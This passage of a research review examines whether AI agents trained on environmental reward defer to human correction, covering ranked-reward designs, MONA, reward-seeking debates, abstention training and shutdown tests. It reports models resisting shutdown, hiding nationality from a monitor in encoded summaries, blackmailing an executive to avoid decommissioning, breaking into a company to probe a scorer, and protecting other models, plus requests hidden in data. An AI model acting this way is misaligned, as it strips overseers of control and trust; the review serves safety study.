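where α₁ to α₅ are the weights from top to bottom. The example meets them, since 300 is above 220, 150 is above 70 and 100 is above 40. An agent that could gain 1.5 on its task by bypassing the person would lose 600 in the deference component.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for the person, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and minimises its impact, then maximises the task reward within those limits. The result holds whatever the two players know and however badly the person judges, so this agent would also wait for the toddler in the self-driving car. The agent still prefers the person to say yes when going ahead would earn more reward. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information. For example, a shop agent might accurately report its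 expected profit but leave out the complaints it expects.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person overseeing the agent carelessly approves everything, so she loses 2 even though the agent behaves perfectly. Nayebi shows that the person's average payoff is at least zero if she stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown and shutdown does no harm on average.

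A real agent would have to learn the components, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. The probability of breaking a rule in a single round is at most

(1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃)·(planning error + 4 × model error),

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions. In the example they are 160, 160 and 60. To keep the probability below 1% with perfect planning, the learned score must be within about 0.086 of the true score, on a scale from −770 to 470. It must be that accurate in every possible situation. The paper's abstract speaks of mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the worst error. A network can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare situation, and an agent that maximises the learned score will tend to seek out such errors.

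The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Breaking a rule now might increase the score in later rounds, so the proof requires each margin to exceed everything those rounds could add. Unless the designer clips the rewards, this holds only when future rewards count for very little. Nayebi says the discount factor γ must be below 1/3 at best, but the conditions require it to be below 1/10. This is because the margin for low impact is at most α₄, while the weights add up to more than 4.5·α₄, since the others have to be larger. Even at 1/10, a reward two steps away would count for only 1% of its value, and over ten rounds the bound would multiply the error by more than a billion. The many-round theorem on benefit to people is useful only if every safe step earns at least the maximum task reward. These results therefore offer little assurance about an agent that plans for months, although the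 one-round result is sound if the learned score is accurate enough.

Nayebi also examines what an inspector could verify after someone has tampered with an agent. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Someone could build an agent that runs another program and breaks the rules if and only if that program finishes. Checking whether this agent ever breaks the rules would then reveal whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

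The inspector can run the agent repeatedly in simulation over a limited number of steps and count violations. Nayebi gives an efficient test that can also keep the agent's code and its users' data private. But an agent counts as safe if its estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so one that broke the rules in 10% of runs would probably pass. A useful audit would need a much stricter threshold and many more runs.

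### Approval one step at a time

An agent has a stake in whether people switch it off tomorrow because it expects to earn rewards after that. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this stake by changing how they train the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an action earns only

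r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or a model that stands in for one. The foresight comes from the overseer, because training gives the agent no other reason to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but no later state or reward.

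Suppose an agent earns 5 points a day for ten days. After the first day there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off for good, and disabling the switch would lose the agent 1 point that day. Disabling it gains an agent that counts all ten days an expected 0.3 × 45 − 1 = 12.5 points, but an agent that counts only the current day loses 1. If the person can also interrupt the agent during the current day, it may still gain by bypassing her, and the overseer has to withhold enough approval to outweigh that gain.

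Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applications, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only that version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers biased the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent could therefore get more reward by encoding the nationality in its rewrite.

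The agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. When a Welsh applicant and an English applicant had identical finances, one of these agents described the Welsh applicant favourably and the English applicant with suspicion. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it made no difference to them. Both kinds of agent kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1, so the monitor could not tell them apart. The results were consistent across five training runs for each method.

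In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty and got much the same results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short horizon removes the incentive to hide information for later use, but weak evidence that the monitor's approval guided the agent. The setting had only two steps, and the researchers designed it to reward cheating.

The loan agents gave up the extra score from using nationality, which nobody wanted them to earn, but in other tasks the loss would matter. AlphaGo's "Move 37" baffled expert players before they saw that it was brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems. Byrnes's complaint that MONA limits long-term planning is fair, because the method works by limiting it.

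MONA also conflicts with Silver and Sutton's reason for using environmental reward. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. So the overseer has to judge each step by how good it looks before anyone sees its results, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking.

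### Wanting a person's judgement and not minding it

| Design | Does the agent want the person's judgement? | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Yes, while the mentor might earn more reward | New strategies that the agent can't show to be safe; practical computation |
| Compensated agent | No, it is indifferent to shutdown | Any help from the agent in keeping the switch working |
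| Safely interruptible learner | No, it learns to ignore interruptions | What the agent could have learned from being stopped |
| Ranked components | It wants to ask, whatever the quality of the answer | Time spent approving every action |
| MONA | It wants approval for the current step | Strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee |

In an assistance game, the agent also benefits when the person decides well. In the original two-outcome example, where Δ was 6, the agent would give up to 6 to let a rational person decide. It would repair a broken switch, tell her what it knew about the action, and wait while she investigated. It would also rather ask someone well informed than someone who approves everything. The designers don't have to foresee every way the agent could bypass her, because the agent would lose the benefit of her decision in each case.

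The case for fixed rules is that an incentive to defer based on uncertainty depends on the agent's goal and beliefs, and can vanish when people most need it. An agent that pursues the environmental signal may never have had this incentive, and one that shares the person's goal but can see its score soon loses most of it. Indifference doesn't fade as the agent learns, and Q-learning already has it under the conditions of the theorem, with no model of what people want. An override like the one Carey prefers works even if the agent is certain and wrong, as long as the agent can't get around it.

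When an agent is rewarded by its environment, the engineering case is stronger for the off switch itself. People can maintain the switch themselves and keep it out of the agent's reach without first having to specify human preferences. This becomes harder as agents become more capable, because people have to block every way around the switch with no help from an indifferent agent.

A designer can also combine the approaches by giving an assistance-game agent an override that it must obey. While the agent is unsure what people want, it has its own reason to keep the override working. Once it becomes certain, it expects a lower payoff whenever someone overrides it by mistake, so the designer would still have to compensate it for shutdown or keep the override beyond its control.

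## Whether agents trained on environmental reward defer in practice

The deference incentive, Δ, applies to a planner that has explicit beliefs about what its actions are worth and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Training on environmental reward produces a neural network, and nobody writes a belief or a goal into it. The reward only determines how training adjusts the network's weights. An agent trained on profit may therefore defer more or less than a planner whose goal is profit.

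### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Alex Turner argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained on reward usually don't come to seek reward itself. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those computations were about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no reason to press it, since no press has reinforced a plan to get the button pressed. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one. He expects reward to be a secondary motive at most.

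A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent keeps trying every action, which Turner thinks no sensible real-world agent would do.

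Turner's argument is convincing for the case he analyses, in which training strengthens or weakens actions directly and the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. He is less sure about agents that train on many different tasks, which might learn to aim for reward because it is what all the tasks have in common. He also did not analyse agents that start out as language models. Today's coding agents fit both descriptions. A capable agent might also try to infer its goal from its reward, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it could never rule out that the goal is the reward itself.

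In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent could want to know this to do the task well, so the incident doesn't refute Turner, but it makes it harder to assume that trained agents ignore the source of their reward.

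Even if Turner is right, that doesn't mean agents will defer. A robot that wants clean floors also loses something it wants when a person switches it off. In a footnote to the essay, the researcher Quintin Pope adds that such a robot would probably want control of the button too, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. The robot has less reason than a reward optimizer to falsify its sensors, but much the same reason to resist correction.

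Stuart Russell describes a different obstacle in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He says that two popular kinds of reinforcement learner, Q-learning and policy-search agents, have no representation of their objective. The reward exists only in the training process, so the agent cannot consider whether its objective is wrong. If he is right, the second premise of the deference argument fails because the agent has nothing to be unsure about. His claim is plausible for a small network that plays a game. However, a language model can at least write that it may have misunderstood the user, and AssistanceZero's network learned to wait for information without being programmed to.

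Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, and Steven Byrnes warns in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* against extending it to agents that learn mainly from experience. Training a language model on human text makes it more likely to write what a person wrote in the same context, so it picks up human behaviour directly, presumably including the habit of stopping when asked. An agent that learned mainly from experience would not acquire that habit in the same way, so tests of language models may overstate how far it would defer.

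### Admitting ignorance

An agent should be able to say when it is unsure, but outcome reward can discourage this. If a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with checkable answers. They gave the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a key fact missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

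They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing those. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable word problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on ordinary school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
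| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

(The first figure in each cell is for training on answerable problems only, the second for the mixture.)

The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. The largest loss of accuracy was 10 percentage points, on a set of 40 contest problems. The models seldom refused even before training, so the mixture added far more refusals than ordinary training had removed. Encouragingly, refusing unanswerable maths problems carried over to factual questions. But someone had to produce and label the unanswerable problems, and when Shi and colleagues checked a sample, about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

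A broader test, *AbstentionBench* (2025), includes questions with too little evidence, false assumptions or no agreed answer. Reasoning training reduced models' willingness to abstain by 24% on average over 20 datasets, though *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this average comes from only two pairs of models. *AbstentionBench* also tested the Tülu models after successive stages of training and found that the stage with verifiable rewards made abstention worse. This comparison is more informative because it tests the same models before and after the change in reward.

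*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models, unlike people given similar tasks, don't stop when they notice that a question is missing information. Rewarding them for reasoning efficiently about whether the task contains all the necessary information improved abstention. The reward in *Abstain-R1* (2026) also requires the model to explain what information it lacks, which is closer to asking a person for it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well on unanswerable questions as some much larger models.

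The reward for admitting ignorance has to be set carefully. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies training that gives a reward of b for a reply nobody checks and r for a reply that passes a check. If a checked reply succeeds with probability p, its average reward is p·r, so training should favour it when p·r/b is above 1. In a maths task where b is the reward for "I don't know", the model learns to decline questions it could often answer if the ratio is below 1. If b is zero, the model has no incentive to decline any question.

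In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, by contrast, the unchecked reply is the dishonest one. The model earns b for calling a program correct and r for calling it buggy and giving an input that makes it fail. Before this training, one model found a valid input in a fraction p = 73.5% of its attempts, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b for trying to find a bug to earn more on average. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with p·r/b above 1 ended with the model almost always giving the unchecked reply. However, when the ratio was raised to 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

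They also found that the order of training matters. On a logic task, they first trained a model with a high reward for the honest reply and then reduced it. The model was still honest in at least 67% of cases, compared with at most 47% when the reward was low from the start. Two agents with the same current reward can therefore behave differently, which supports Turner's view that you can't tell what training has produced from the reward function alone. In an easier version of the task, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state could still identify the true answer after the model had stopped giving it.

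Tests of abstention measure a first step toward deference, because the person has nothing to decide once the model has declined. Suppose a user's request for a code change has two equally likely meanings, and hidden tests check for the right one. If the agent can reply only once during training, guessing gets an average reward of 0.5 and asking a question gets 0. If a simulated user answers questions and the agent can then finish the work, asking first gets close to 1. Training with the same tests can therefore lead an agent either to guess or to ask, depending on whether anyone answers its questions during training.

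### Accepting shutdown

The best-known shutdown test comes from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

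Telling the models to comply with shutdown lowered their rate of resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites rates of up to 97% for some models even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so the effect of such an instruction evidently depends on its wording.

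Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. It used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Gemini complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, 84% with an instruction to comply, and 100% when the prompt said that complying took precedence over the maths and explained how to do it. Compliance was still 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini. Even without the clarified instructions, Gemini complied in 100% of runs when the shutdown request came after it had finished its task.

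The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, since Gemini often treated the shutdown message as a possible trick or as part of the puzzle. In the comments on the post, one reader replied that staying switched on to finish a task is exactly the reasoning people worry about, and that a clear instruction only outweighs it. A team member answered that the reasoning was specific to the task and gave no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

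The team is right about survival, but the reader's point matters more for deference. Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists the off switch without any survival drive. Gemini's perfect compliance with the clarified prompt doesn't show the kind of deference found in an assistance game. It may have followed a rule that ranked shutdown above the task, as Nayebi's agent does, without treating the person's decision as information about the task's value.

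Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested more varied situations by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and asking seven models how they would continue. The 63,000 tests used recordings from two benchmarks and from real developers' sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

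The next table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Biyani and colleagues also sent requests that the model had no way to check, and hid others in files and query results that the model read. A model should ignore the hidden requests, because anyone able to edit the data could have put them there.

| Model | Ignores a request it can check | Ignores a request it can't check | Stops for a hidden request |
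|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so the first two columns alone make it look more deferential than it is. An agent that stops for anyone isn't leaving the decision to the person in charge. Fable 5 did best once it could check who was asking, which suggests that many of its earlier refusals came from doubt about the sender.

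That explanation doesn't cover every refusal. In the developers' sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after a check had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. When a warning about its token budget also told it to stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the apparent refusals, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, probably by mistake.

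Refusals on SWE-bench rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of the recordings, as one would expect of agents trying to finish. On Terminal-Bench they peaked near the middle and then fell, so this pattern isn't general. Biyani and colleagues note that their method cannot detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send a request. Such an agent would get a perfect score, even though this persuasion counts as bypassing the person in the off-switch game.

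### Pursuing instrumental goals

Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps an agent achieve many final goals. Others include acquiring resources and evading monitoring. If outcome reward makes agents more single-minded, they should pursue such goals more often the longer they are trained on it.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with public versions from successive stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 written scenarios, and another model judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to evade shutdown.

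| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| 200 steps of verifiable rewards | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| 800 steps | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started to. An exact sign test on these 16 changes gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at step 200. Response length may also have affected the result, because Alparslan and colleagues capped every response at 1,024, presumably tokens. Reasoning models often write more as training continues, so the cap may have cut off more of the later responses before they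 reached a plan.

If the decline is real, prolonged training on checkable tasks can reduce instrumental reasoning, at least in theory. The increase after preference training is just as important because it leaves no neutral baseline for comparing outcome-trained and preference-trained models. Earlier evidence is consistent with this increase. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that more training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown.

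Prompts can change these scores much more than training did. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested two versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same 76 scenarios. When a short addition to the prompt encouraged the model to keep control and avoid interruption, the instruction-tuned version gave instrumental responses in 82% of cases and the reasoning version in 73%. When the addition instead required transparency and acceptance of human overrides, the rates fell to 3% and 4%. A difference of ten or twenty points between two models could therefore reflect how each responds to the prompt.

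Observing what agents do on a computer gives better evidence than reading their written plans. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten models as command-line agents and scored what they did to the system. Instrumental behaviour was rare in the 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases and three tasks for 85%, which suggests that the behaviour comes from particular models and situations rather than a tendency that outcome reward gives every agent.

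### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies tests whether an agent defers because it is unsure of its goal. The shutdown tests state the task in the prompt, and they compare finished models that differ in size, data, preference training and many other ways besides their use of environmental reward. The checkpoint studies come closer because they follow one model through training, but they measure abstention or written reasoning. MONA's experiment compared two training methods on the same task, but it tested whether agents cheated, not whether they accepted correction.

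Human text is another possible cause. *The Law of Stop* cites an Anthropic study set in a simulated company, where leading models blackmailed the executive responsible for their planned decommissioning in 79% to 96% of runs. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running, and suggests the models may have been imitating human concern for others. A model could learn either behaviour from stories, whatever reward it later received.

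A better experiment would train two agents from the same starting model on the same coding tasks, with the same hidden tests computing the reward. One agent would see a full specification of what the user wants, while the other would see only a vague request and have to infer the rest from a simulated user's messages and edits. Neither would see its score during a task or encounter a shutdown request in training, so any difference in how they respond to shutdown requests would have to come from whether they could see the goal.

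After training, researchers would let the user interrupt both agents on new tasks, either by undoing an edit or by ordering a halt. The agents would need some way to bypass the user, as in the off-switch game. Each agent would get a full specification for some tasks and a vague request for others, to separate the effect of what it knows at the time from the effect of its training. Some interruptions would reflect the user's real goal, and the rest would be random. The prompts would not include instructions about whether to accept interruptions, because such instructions strongly affected Gemini and Grok.

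If the deference argument describes trained networks, the agent from the hidden-goal arm should accept informative corrections more often than random ones, and should become less willing to accept either once it has the full specification. If it accepts both kinds equally, with or without the full specification, it has probably learned to obey. If the agents from both arms behave alike, hiding the goal has made no detectable difference, and the language model's earlier training may be the main influence.

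The experiment would need about 1,270 independent trials per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in non-compliance from 3.6%, the overall rate on Terminal-Bench, to 1.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Each arm would also need several separately trained agents, because trials of one network aren't fully independent and two runs of the same training can produce agents that behave differently.
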